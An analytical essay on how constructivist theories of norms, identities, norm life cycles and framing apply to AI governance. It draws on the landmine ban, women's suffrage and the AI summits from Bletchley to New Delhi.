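# How norms and national identities shape AI governance: constructivist accounts

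## What constructivists claim about ideas, norms and identities in world politics

Constructivists are international relations theorists who explain what states do partly by the ideas that governments and peoples share about what a state should be and which acts are proper or shameful. They accept that armies and money matter, but hold that their effect depends on what people take them to mean, and that shared ideas help form the interests states pursue. AI governance is the laws, agreements, standards and habits by which governments, companies and international organisations try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Constructivists who study it ask why officials come to see one use of AI as ordinary and another as unthinkable, and whether that judgement changes what their governments do.

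Nicholas Onuf introduced the word "constructivism" to international relations in 1989, as the Cold War began to end in a way that the leading theories had not treated as possible. In *When "Old" Constructivism Was New* (2024), Martha Finnemore and Alexander Wendt, who helped to found the school, cite surveys of more than 1,000 international relations scholars in which the share naming constructivism as their own approach rose from 15 per cent in 2004 to 25 per cent in 2017. They also warn against treating it as quite the same kind of rival as realism. Constructivism has no political programme. Like rational choice, it is a general social theory that has no specific content until a researcher specifies who the actors are and what they believe, so it does not by itself predict whether states will restrain AI.

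### Power, interests and shared ideas

Realists explain world politics by power. They begin from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, and infer that each state must look after its own safety. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, reduced the structure of the international system to the distribution of material capabilities among states under anarchy. On this view, governments worry about who gains more from any deal, and international institutions reflect the power of the states behind them. Rationalist institutionalists, of whom Robert Keohane is the best known, also assume self-interested states but expect more cooperation from them. They argue that states bargain strategically but share some interests, and set up institutions to overcome obstacles to acting on them, such as poor information about one another or promises that nobody can enforce. Both schools mostly take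 what states want as given.

Constructivists treat what states want and whom they fear as open questions. In *Constructing International Politics*, a reply to the realist John Mearsheimer, Wendt (1995) gave an example that textbooks still repeat. Five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because Americans regard the British as friends and the North Koreans as enemies.

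Wendt's illustration, in which Britain has a hundred nuclear weapons for every North Korean one, is out of date. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that North Korea may have assembled around 60 warheads. Britain raised the upper limit on its stockpile from 225 to 260 in 2021, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The ratio is therefore now little more than four to one at most, and North Korea's smaller arsenal is still the one that alarms Washington.

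A realist can answer that Britain became an ally because the two countries faced common enemies, so their friendship is itself a product of power. Wendt replied that realists who bring in ideology, or who ask whether a state is content with the existing order, are using social facts in a theory that was supposed to do without them. This is a fair criticism of Waltz's strict version of realism, but it applies less to older realists such as E. H. Carr and Hans Morgenthau. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) point out in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* that these older realists wrote at length about morality and never claimed that only material strength counted.

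Wendt accepted Mearsheimer's premises that states live in anarchy, have the means to attack, cannot be certain of one another's intentions, want to survive, and act rationally. He denied that war and rivalry follow from them. Suppose one state arms. Its neighbour feels threatened, assumes the worst and arms in turn, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to arm. After some years, each government defines its interest as looking after itself at the other's expense, and both have good evidence for doing so. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. States that have built up trust, such as the United States and Canada, live under the same anarchy but settle their disputes without thinking of war.

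Wendt's historical case was Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to see that Soviet conduct was helping to keep the Cold War going and began reassuring the West. Wendt conceded that the Soviet nuclear arsenal gave Gorbachev a margin of safety, but argued that another leader in the same material position might have responded to decline with aggression. One case cannot settle that, but it shows how constructivists differ from neorealists, who expect a state's material position to determine its policy, whoever holds office.

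Wendt insisted that constructivism is neutral between conflict and cooperation. He also held that people cannot always undo what they have constructed, since each side's expectations may keep confirming the other's. For example, two governments that each expect the other to race for powerful AI could both start racing and so confirm those expectations.

### Norms, identities and two ways of deciding

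A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for actors with a given identity. Finnemore and Sikkink stress its "oughtness", meaning that people who hold a norm believe one should follow it and think worse of those who do not. This separates a norm from a habit or a technical convention. A norm is not necessarily good. Slaveholders and many others once believed that slavery was proper, and Finnemore and Sikkink argue that the institution would have been impossible without that belief. Norms also vary in reach and strength. Some hold only within a region, and most begin as the demand of a few advocates and pass through stages that Finnemore and Sikkink call a life cycle.

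Regulative norms order and limit behaviour. A rule requiring companies to test an AI model for dangerous abilities before release would be regulative. Constitutive norms define who an actor is or what counts as an activity. The norms of sovereignty, for example, turn the people who control a capital into a government with which others can sign treaties. AI governance also has constitutive disputes. Diplomats working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, struggled for years to agree on what a lethal autonomous weapons system is. Without a shared definition, negotiators will find it hard to prohibit such systems. The diplomats had reached only a preliminary working definition when Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

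In this literature, a state's identity is its people's understanding of what kind of state it is, which other states recognise or dispute. Wendt distinguishes several kinds of identity. A state can have a type identity, such as being a democracy, and a role identity, such as ally or rival, which depends on its relations with other states. It may also share a collective identity with others, as members of the European Union do to some degree. Finnemore and Wendt link identity directly to interests, writing that actors "cannot know what their interests are until they know who they are".

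The organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen distinguished two ways of deciding, one of which depends on the actor's identity. Under the logic of consequences, an actor compares the likely results of each option to work out how to get what it wants. Under the logic of appropriateness, it asks what kind of situation this is and what someone like itself should do in it. Officials debating whether software may select targets follow the logic of consequences when they estimate casualties, and the logic of appropriateness when someone objects that a country like theirs does not leave killing to a machine. As March and Olsen emphasised, most real decisions involve both logics, so it is usually more useful to ask how much each contributes.

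Disputes over norms in AI governance increasingly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some campaigners want a norm against building superintelligence, AI that greatly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry most about superintelligence that its makers could not reliably direct or stop.

### Telling a norm from fear or indifference

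A government may leave a weapon unused because its leaders think using it would be wrong, because they fear the victim would strike back, or because it is clumsy and something cheaper does the job. The record looks the same in each case, so scholars can still argue over how much of the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 is due to a "nuclear taboo". Nobody is known to have built a superintelligence, but this is not evidence of a norm against building one, because it may be that nobody is able to.

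One way to distinguish these explanations is to look for situations in which they predict different behavior. Fear of retaliation should restrain a government only against opponents who can retaliate. If a government holds back because it sees no use for a capability, it should stop holding back once it finds one. If a norm is restraining it, the restraint should last at least for a time after either change, even at some disadvantage to the state. Such situations are rare, and historians seldom find one in which only one thing has changed.

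Researchers therefore also study what people say and do around the act. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that all evidence of norms is indirect, but add that the same is true of interests and threats. They also insist on defining a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. It would be circular to infer a norm from restraint and then use that norm to explain the restraint.

Finnemore and Sikkink's preferred evidence for a norm is the justifications people give for their actions. In the 1990s, as the movement against landmines grew, American officials explained at length why they felt they had to keep using mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that without an emerging norm, the officials would have had nothing to explain. An official who pleads special circumstances concedes the rule, one who says no such rule exists contests it, and one who says only that the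 act would be imprudent is calculating consequences. Justification can show that officials recognise a norm even while they decline to obey it, as the Americans did by keeping the mines in Korea.

Concealment is another sign of a norm, because people who expect others to condemn an act have a reason to deny or hide it. A government that sees nothing shameful in what it does will often do it openly and may boast about it. But concealment is a less reliable sign than justification, because secrecy has so many other motives. In 2021 Britain announced that it would raise the limit on its nuclear warheads and stop disclosing how many it had. SIPRI records that in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron similarly ordered an increase in France's arsenal and ended publication of its size. Both governments announced their policies openly and withheld the numbers to keep them from rivals, not out of shame.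 Denial of the act itself is stronger evidence of a norm, especially when a government denies it to allies or its own public, because military secrecy is a weaker motive there. For AI companies, one also has to allow for the commercial motive of guarding methods from competitors.

The remaining sign of a norm is how others react when a state breaches it. If they share the norm, we would expect them to disapprove. Disapproval is stronger evidence when it comes from states that the breach did not harm, or from the violator's friends, since victims and rivals would protest anyway. Silence is harder to interpret. When everybody complies, it may mean that the norm is so deeply rooted that nobody thinks to mention it, as Finnemore and Sikkink observe, but after an open violation it suggests that few people cared.

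### Whether norms merely follow interests

Rationalists object to these claims, arguing that states back the norms that suit them and drop them when they become more burdensome. They argue that strong states write the rules and weak ones sign to win favour or escape a penalty. Mearsheimer has argued that norms matter only at the margins and that leaders' moral appeals often reflect self-interest. Other rationalists take norms seriously and explain them by incentives, reputation and information. In their view, a government keeps a rule because a reputation for keeping rules benefits it later.

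This second version is harder to answer because it could account for all the marks just described. A government that did not believe in a norm would still justify itself, hide its breaches and condemn those of its rivals if it expected a penalty for being caught breaking it. The marks are therefore good evidence that some audience holds the norm, but weaker evidence that the actor has adopted it.

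Constructivists reply that interests need explaining too. A reputation for breaking a rule does harm only if somebody minds, and rationalists still have to explain why. Sometimes people object out of another interest, as when they are the likely victims, but often the reason is less obvious. Finnemore's work in the 1990s traced the spread of government science bureaucracies to the influence of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organisation. States came to want these bureaucracies after acquiring a new idea of what a modern state should have. An account that starts from fixed preferences leaves out this change in what states wanted.

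Constructivists disagree about how far to press this reply. Wendt thinks it is a mistake to ask when ideas matter as opposed to power and interest. In his view ideas always matter, because power and interest have no effects apart from the shared knowledge that gives them meaning. That may be true, but a claim that holds in every case cannot help anyone decide a particular one. Finnemore and Sikkink are more useful here. They want norm researchers to test rival explanations against systematic evidence, and they cite David Lumsdaine's study of foreign aid, which tested moral motives against the alternatives and found that morality played a significant part. They also reject the idea that norms and rational calculation exclude each other, since activists who want to change what a government regards as decent may calculate carefully how to do it. On this view, rationalists and constructivists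 can agree about much of what happens, but they still differ over whether states keep a norm after the incentive has gone and whether long argument changes what states want.

Many cases in AI governance fit every explanation. When the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, an analyst of power could point to its wish to turn a large market into influence over global standards, as it had done with data protection. An analyst of interests could argue that common rules protect against a race to the bottom. Tallberg and colleagues mention both motives, as well as early findings that civil society groups had pressed norms of fundamental rights on the drafters. The law's existence alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

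### Constructivist work on AI

In their 2023 research agenda, Tallberg and colleagues judged existing work on the global governance of AI to be mainly descriptive or policy-oriented, and proposed power, interests and ideas as three sources of explanation. Under ideas, they asked how norms within societies shape international positions, who campaigns for new norms, and whether established institutions would change what their members regard as proper. They suspected that informal networks of programmers had been an overlooked source of norms. Scholars have since taken up parts of this agenda. *Different fields, different appropriateness?* (2025) traces how China forms its stance on AI governance before projecting it abroad, and describes a pluralistic process. *The Missing Norm Champions* (2026), a conference paper, reports that more than 60 countries have published national AI policies since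 2016 without any push from international organisations, which fits poorly with Finnemore's finding about UNESCO. Others doubt that existing approaches to norms are enough. Huelss and Bode (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, ask whether norm research is equipped for technologies that may themselves shape norms, and Slavina (2025), in *AI as a Political Artefact*, argues that engineers build normative commitments into AI systems through their design choices, before any diplomat discusses them. The field is still young, and in August 2025 *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed the emergence of AI-specific norms as a subject for future research. The norm with the highest stakes is still largely absent. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of work on global AI governance, identifies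 the lack of red lines, in particular against uncontrollable AI, as the field's global deficit.

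## The norm life cycle and its critics

The "life cycle" that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed in 1998 is the best-known constructivist account of how norms spread. They drew it from existing research in political science, sociology and law, and illustrated it mainly with women's suffrage and the laws of war. Governments had no obvious interest in promoting women's suffrage, so self-interest explains its spread poorly, and war is where one would least expect norms to restrain anyone.

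In the first stage, emergence, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. If enough governments do so, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which others adopt it quickly. At the end of the cascade, people may internalize the norm, taking it for granted and no longer debating it.

| Stage | Main actors | Motives | Dominant mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through organisations | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
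| Cascade | Governments that have already adopted the norm, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Socialization |
| Internalization | Professions and the bureaucracies they staff | Hardly any conscious motive, since people comply as a matter of course | Habit and institutionalization |

### From persuasion to habit

Norm entrepreneurs, people who try to persuade others to adopt a new norm, start the process. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to treat captured medics as neutrals rather than spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink think it is very difficult to explain why such people act without appealing to empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. They add that many entrepreneurs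 act on a new understanding of their interests rather than against those interests. The suffragists, for example, believed that women needed the vote, but they first had to convince most women of this.

A new norm also has to compete with older ones. Suffragettes broke windows, went on hunger strike and refused to pay taxes, all improper by the standards of their time. The logic of appropriateness explains less at this stage than later, because campaigners and their opponents disagree about what is appropriate.

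Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and it can influence which norms they are able to promote. Many economists at the World Bank resisted norms about relieving poverty and meeting basic needs because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. An organisation like the Bank has resources it can use to press poor states, whereas a network of campaign groups can rarely coerce a powerful government and has to persuade it. Such a network can be very loose. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines had no secretariat or central office that could direct its member groups, according to an account of the same name on the Nobel Prize website.

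Before a norm spreads widely, governments usually write it into treaties or the rules of international organisations. This clarifies what counts as a violation and gives governments procedures for punishing violations together. But a norm can spread without this step. Countries in the Americas set up an Inter-American Commission of Women in 1928, but women's suffrage cascaded in much the same way in regions that had no such body.

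During the cascade, governments that have adopted the norm praise those that follow and criticise those that do not, sometimes adding sanctions or rewards. Finnemore and Sikkink call this socialization, and international organisations and campaigners take part in it too. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach their soldiers the new rules, collected reports of violations and publicised them.

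Governments give in to this pressure partly for legitimacy, since citizens judge them in part by what other countries say about them. They may also want to show that they belong, and leaders want to think well of themselves and to have others think well of them. The evidence for these last two motives comes largely from experiments on individuals, some of whom will say something plainly false to avoid disagreeing with a group. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that generalising from individuals to states is difficult. Since their model also allows for sanctions and rewards, a rapid cascade is not in itself evidence that shame or the wish to belong drove it.

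Finnemore and Sikkink call a norm internalized when it is rarely questioned. Few people today, for example, ask whether armies should spare medics. They attribute much of this to professional training, which teaches doctors to value life above all else and soldiers to sacrifice lives for certain strategic goals. As governments hire more professionals, they expect policy to reflect what these professions teach. Habit can also internalize norms, but more slowly. Early theorists of European integration expected officials who often worked together on technical tasks to come to trust one another and eventually to see themselves differently. Some norms may also grow out of routine practice without a campaign, and *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* tries to combine research on practices with research on norms.

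Finnemore and Sikkink also collected hypotheses about which norms succeed. On these hypotheses, a norm is more likely to succeed if it is clear, if admired states hold it and if campaigners can tie it to a norm that people already accept, and governments insecure about their standing adopt new norms more eagerly. Sikkink and Margaret Keck had argued that norms of legal equality spread especially well, and that norms against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people do too when the chain from cause to harm is short. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance movement, which many of the same people organised, never reached a tipping point.

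### The tipping point and the landmine ban

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely starts to cascade before about one third of states have adopted it. For women's suffrage, they relied on a quantitative study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan. Between the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls in 1848 and 1930, twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed in 1930, gave women the vote. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

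If twenty states were a third of the total, there were about sixty states in 1930, yet sixty-eight had adopted women's suffrage by 1950. At least some of the later adopters must therefore have been new states, whose founders could include women from the start without overturning an old rule. The change in who pressed for reform is better evidence of a tipping point than these numbers. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards some did so without such pressure.

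The landmine ban moved much faster. *The Landmine Ban and NGOs*, a study of the campaign, reports that as late as 1994 all states agreed that anti-personnel mines were legal. Belgium passed the first national law for a comprehensive ban in March 1995. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban, about a third of all states by Finnemore and Sikkink's count. France and Britain, which both produced mines, backed the treaty in the middle of that year. Governments signed it in Ottawa that December, 122 of them according to Human Rights Watch. Finnemore and Sikkink give the number as 124 and mistakenly write that these states "ratified" the treaty. Ratification, the step by which a state binds itself, took longer. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any major international agreement before it.

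The landmine case fits the one-third estimate but is weak evidence for it. Support reached a third of states at almost the same time as France and Britain joined, so it is unclear whether the number of supporters mattered or the backing of those two countries. Both had also just elected new governments, which might have changed policy anyway. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force may serve as a rough measure of critical mass. The mine treaty needed forty and received the fortieth in September 1998, nine months after 122 states had signed, so by this measure the tipping point came after the cascade.

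Finnemore and Sikkink also argue that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if its absence would compromise the norm's purpose. France and Britain were critical to the ban on land mines, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela, whose support for the treaty especially influenced other African governments.

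The United States at first supported a ban on landmines and then refused to sign the treaty. Russia, China and India also stayed out. These countries held very large stocks of mines, so they should have counted as critical states by Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, yet the norm cascaded without them. Finnemore and Sikkink answer that a cascade needs only some of the critical states. This is reasonable, but it makes the idea less useful for prediction, because nobody can say beforehand which critical states must support a norm for it to cascade.

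Which states a norm needs probably depends on what the norm is for. A mine ban does some good even if large powers stay out, because each state that stops laying mines spares people who would have stepped on them. But a ban on uncontrollable superintelligence could fail for everyone if a single developer stayed outside it. Its critical states would be those where somebody could build such a system, and it would need all of them to join.

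### Why cascades are hard to predict

Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot specify in advance when or where they will. A simple model from sociology, which Finnemore and Sikkink do not use, helps to show why prediction is so hard. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must join before he or she will. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, one person breaks a window, a second joins, then a third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, only one person riots.

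The same kind of model works for states and norms. Suppose ten states are considering a norm and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 adopts the norm on its own. That is enough for the state with threshold 1 to adopt, those two are enough for the state with threshold 2, and one more state adopts each round until all ten have. If *n*(*t*) states have adopted after round *t*, with *n*(0) = 0, then *n*(*t* + 1) is the number of states whose threshold is *n*(*t*) or lower.

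If the second state's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first state still adopts, but every other state needs at least two earlier adopters, so adoption stops there. This change raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6 but cuts the number of adopters from ten to one.

A small push can also restart the process. Suppose campaigners in the second case win over the most reluctant state, whose threshold is 9. That makes two adopters, enough to bring in both states with a threshold of 2. With four adopters, the states with thresholds of 3 and 4 join, and the rest follow in two more rounds. What entrepreneurs achieve with the same effort may thus depend heavily on how close the other states are to adopting.

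An observer who saw only one adopter might conclude that the other nine states were hostile to the norm, even though one more adoption would have led them to accept it. Granovetter concluded more generally that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group ends up doing. This inference is even harder for real states because nobody can observe their thresholds, governments may misstate them, and some adopters have more influence than others.

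The model is also awkward for constructivists. Granovetter's rioters are rational, and their preferences do not change as the riot grows. They join because joining becomes safer. Similarly, a country that exports mines might accept a ban because most of its customers already had, without anyone there coming to think mines shameful. Rapid adoption by many countries is therefore compatible with both rationalist and constructivist explanations.

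### Norms that change meaning as they spread

Researchers who count a norm's adopters assume that they have all adopted the same thing. Krook and True (2010), in *Rethinking the life cycles of international norms*, object that in the usual models, a norm's adoption is dynamic but its content is fixed. They see norms as processes that keep developing after they emerge, through disputes over a norm's meaning and changes in the norms around it.

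Krook and True traced two gender equality norms at the United Nations. Gender-balanced decision-making means bringing more women into the bodies that make decisions, and gender mainstreaming means considering the effects on women and men in every area of policy. The two norms came from different policy fields and converged briefly in the mid-1990s, but have since developed largely apart and often in tension with each other. A researcher who counted the governments that endorsed "gender equality" would have recorded one cascade and missed the differences between the two norms.

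Finnemore and Sikkink anticipated part of the objection. They write that domestic politics filters international norms and leads countries to interpret them differently, and that treaties help by specifying what counts as a violation. This defence is stronger for precisely defined norms. The mine treaty defines an anti-personnel mine, so a government that keeps such mines for use in war cannot easily claim to comply. A broad commitment to equality, or to "responsible" AI, leaves governments far more room to agree on the words while doing different things.

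In *A Theory of Contestation* (2014), Antje Wiener goes further and argues that people dispute norms throughout their existence, because officials and citizens with different backgrounds bring different expectations to the same rule. She thinks those who must live under a norm may accept it more readily if they have had a chance to challenge it, so she does not treat dispute as a sign of failure. Her account conflicts with the third stage of the life cycle, in which broad public debate has ended. Finnemore and Sikkink also stress contestation, but mainly while a norm is emerging.

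Women's rights provide some support for both views. Hardly any government now argues that women should not vote. But in *Norm Spoiling* (2018), Sanders described an increasingly well-organised coalition of conservative governments and private groups trying to limit and roll back women's rights principles in UN treaties and declarations. People seem to have internalised one part of the agenda and to still be fighting over the rest, decades after most states joined the main treaty. So the fact that most states have accepted a norm is poor evidence that the argument about it is over.

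### Norms that die and campaigns that never start

Critics often complain that the life cycle runs in one direction. Finnemore and Sikkink said that a norm need not complete the cycle and that many never reach a tipping point, but their model has no stage for decline. It does allow for replacement, since a new norm can compete with an established one. *Emergence, Development and Death*, a chapter on norms in international society, treats the life cycle as useful and extends it to the death of norms, but argues that the idea needs a broader theory of how social structures change.

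In *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn offered an explanation of how norms decline. If some actors violate a norm and go unpunished, others start to violate it too, and compliance can break down much as it once spread. A rival norm may then replace the old one, or the old one may lapse without a replacement.

The rules on submarine warfare fit this account. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. At Nuremberg, the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule but did not base his sentence on it, because of similar British and American conduct. A realist would expect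 this outcome, because a submarine that surfaces to give warning loses its main advantage. Both explanations may be right, since states tend to break a rule that puts them at a disadvantage, which leaves few in a position to punish violations.

The landmine ban is now under similar strain. The norm cascaded without Russia, a critical state that never joined the treaty and later used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. It weakened first among Russia's neighbours, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty.

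Realists can fairly cite the withdrawals as evidence that fear outweighed the norm. But all five countries stayed in the treaty for three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, longer than one would expect if the norm had no influence on them, though bureaucratic delay may explain some of that time. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states also justified the decision at length, citing the danger from Russia, and promised to keep respecting humanitarian law. In effect, they argued that their circumstances were exceptional and did not contest the rule. If countries that face no comparable threat also begin to leave, it will be harder to argue that the norm survives.

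In *Lost Causes* (2014), Charli Carpenter studied the start of the cycle and showed that entrepreneurs usually need a large, well-connected organisation, such as Human Rights Watch or the Red Cross, to take up their cause before governments will notice it. These gatekeepers turn many causes away. They consider how much harm is at stake, but also whether an issue fits their mandate, who else is working on it and how it would affect their relations with allies. Campaigners against the circumcision of infant boys, for instance, found little support among the major human rights organisations, even though these already opposed the cutting of girls.

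Carpenter's findings add to Finnemore and Sikkink's account of organisational platforms and are consistent with it, but they also show that studying only successes can be misleading. For example, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms have begun to spread faster, because women's suffrage took eighty years to emerge while the norm against violence against women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty. But a campaign that began in the 1970s could appear among the successes of 1998 only if it had moved quickly. Slower campaigns of the same age were still under way or had been abandoned, and those that the gatekeepers turned away may have left hardly any record.

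## Describing AI as an ethics issue, an innovation race or an existential threat

Before an organisation such as Human Rights Watch takes up a cause, somebody has to describe it as a problem that people have caused and could fix. Scholars call such a description a frame. Robert Entman, a communication scholar, wrote in *Framing* (1993) that people frame an issue by making some aspects of it more prominent, in a way that suggests what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. Finnemore and Sikkink treat framing as an essential part of what norm entrepreneurs do.

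The campaign against landmines shows how framing can change who is blamed for a problem and which remedies seem adequate. Until the early 1990s, most governments regarded mines as ordinary weapons that some armies used carelessly. On that view, the army that laid the mine was to blame, and the obvious remedy was to require armies to record where their minefields were. Campaigners argued that the weapon itself was the problem, because mines harm soldiers and children alike and stay dangerous after the war ends. This made the companies and governments that produced and sold mines responsible too, and better maps no longer seemed enough. The campaigners could make this argument by emphasizing different facts, without disputing the ones governments relied on.

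People who argue about AI rely heavily on three frames, which lead to different policies.

| Frame | Problem | Who is responsible | Remedies that look natural | Remedies that look absurd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | AI systems treat people unfairly or violate their rights | Companies and public bodies that build or use the systems | Audits, impact assessments, bans on particular uses | Waiting for better technology while people suffer harm |
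| Innovation race | A rival may take the lead in AI | Governments that help or hinder their own industry | Subsidies, data centres, export controls, lighter regulation | Slowing down alone |
| Existential threat | Humans may lose control of very capable AI | Developers of frontier models and the governments that permit them | Safety tests, limits on capabilities, a pause | Releasing a system first and fixing it later |

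### Where the three frames came from

The ethics frame grew out of evidence about systems already in use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software used by American courts to predict reoffending wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Computer scientists, lawyers and civil society groups took up such cases, and international organisations followed. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's members adopted in 2021, is typical. It calls for governments to assess how AI systems affect people and rejects the use of these systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. These are limits on what people may do with AI, so someone who thinks only in these terms has little reason to object to a more capable model, provided its owners use it fairly.

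The race frame is older than the current generation of chatbots. In *Contending Frames*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and used keywords to look for four frames. An article counted towards the "AI Competition" frame if a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik" or "rivalry" appeared within about 20 characters of a mention of AI. This frame occurred 1,702 times, more than twice as often as "Killer Robots", "World Without Work" or "Economic Gold Rush". As a share of articles about AI, it peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan.

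Companies helped to spread the race frame. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, accounted for 380 of the 1,702 occurrences, while *The New York Times* accounted for 105 and wrote about killer robots slightly more often. Some of these articles presumably described ordinary business rivalry, since the keywords did not distinguish competition between firms from competition between countries. The race frame was the most common of the four frames, but around 97 per cent of the articles on AI used none of them.

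Governments have since adopted the race frame openly. In July 2025 the Trump administration published "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan", which lists more than 90 federal actions, according to the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a US government that had left AI largely to the market and now wants influence over the whole industry, from chips to applications, mainly to beat China. The race frame can justify more state control as easily as less, but it makes it hard to defend any measure that would slow only one's own side.

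The existential frame began with mathematicians and philosophers. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines and would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience in 2014. As late as 2021, Imbrie and colleagues did not treat existential risk as a separate frame, and counted articles that mentioned AI and "existential risk" under the "killer robots" frame.

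The best-known text describing AI as an existential threat is a single sentence that leading AI scientists and company heads signed in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not specify who is responsible or what they should do, which may be why the heads of the companies building the most capable models could sign beside their critics. The comparison with nuclear war does hint that AI safety should not be left to trial and error, since few people would accept that approach to nuclear safety.

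The three frames share assumptions about AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* analyses documents that governments have agreed at the United Nations, the OECD, NATO and elsewhere, and finds that they regularly present AI as the start of a new era, as inevitable, and as a mixture of opportunities and risks. It calls the presentation of AI as inevitable "determinism". Determinism matters for any norm against building a particular kind of AI, because a diplomat who has already agreed that the technology will arrive can argue about how to prepare for it but will find it awkward to propose that nobody build it.

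### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits that began in 2023 produced a series of comparable texts in which the frames can be traced. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park, the site of its wartime codebreaking, and called it the AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also stated that the developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility for the models' safety.

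The declaration contains a mild version of the existential frame. It does not mention extinction, and its remedies are tests, evaluations, transparency and shared scientific research. The governments also used the other frames. They began with AI's promise for prosperity, then discussed fairness, bias and privacy before turning to frontier AI. After that, they asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

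At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union made innovation and inclusivity goals equal to safety. But the strongest promise of the summit series was also made there, when sixteen AI companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. Official language had become less alarming even though the commitments had become stricter, so policy can't be inferred directly from a declaration's wording.

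France and India chaired the next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, which the French hosts called the AI Action Summit. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) starts from a "major paradigm shift" and is concerned mainly with access to AI, competition between firms, work and the environment. The signatories praised what Bletchley and Seoul had done for safety, but the danger they named was to the integrity of information, and they did not repeat the warning about catastrophe. Parts of the ethics frame had become central, as had development, which had been a secondary concern at Bletchley.

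Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union as signatories. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was there to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough about national security. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American objection came from the race frame, while the British one kept some of Bletchley's concerns and attached them to security, a cause that few governments dispute. This is an example of grafting, which means tying a new norm to one that others already accept.

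The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), a *Fortune* report whose headline also included the phrase "$200 billion boost". In the summit's declaration, governments organised their cooperation under seven "chakras", or pillars, and began from the principle that AI fulfils its promise only when all humanity shares the benefits (AI Impact Summit, 2026). *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists the pillars' subjects, including economic growth, science, access to AI resources and secure systems.

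Governments at Bletchley wanted AI safety in order to prevent catastrophic harm, but in New Delhi they treated it as a condition for people to adopt AI and profit from it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the governments in New Delhi called secure and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". Someone who accepts that reasoning will favour standards and certification, but would find it hard to explain why a popular and profitable system should not exist.

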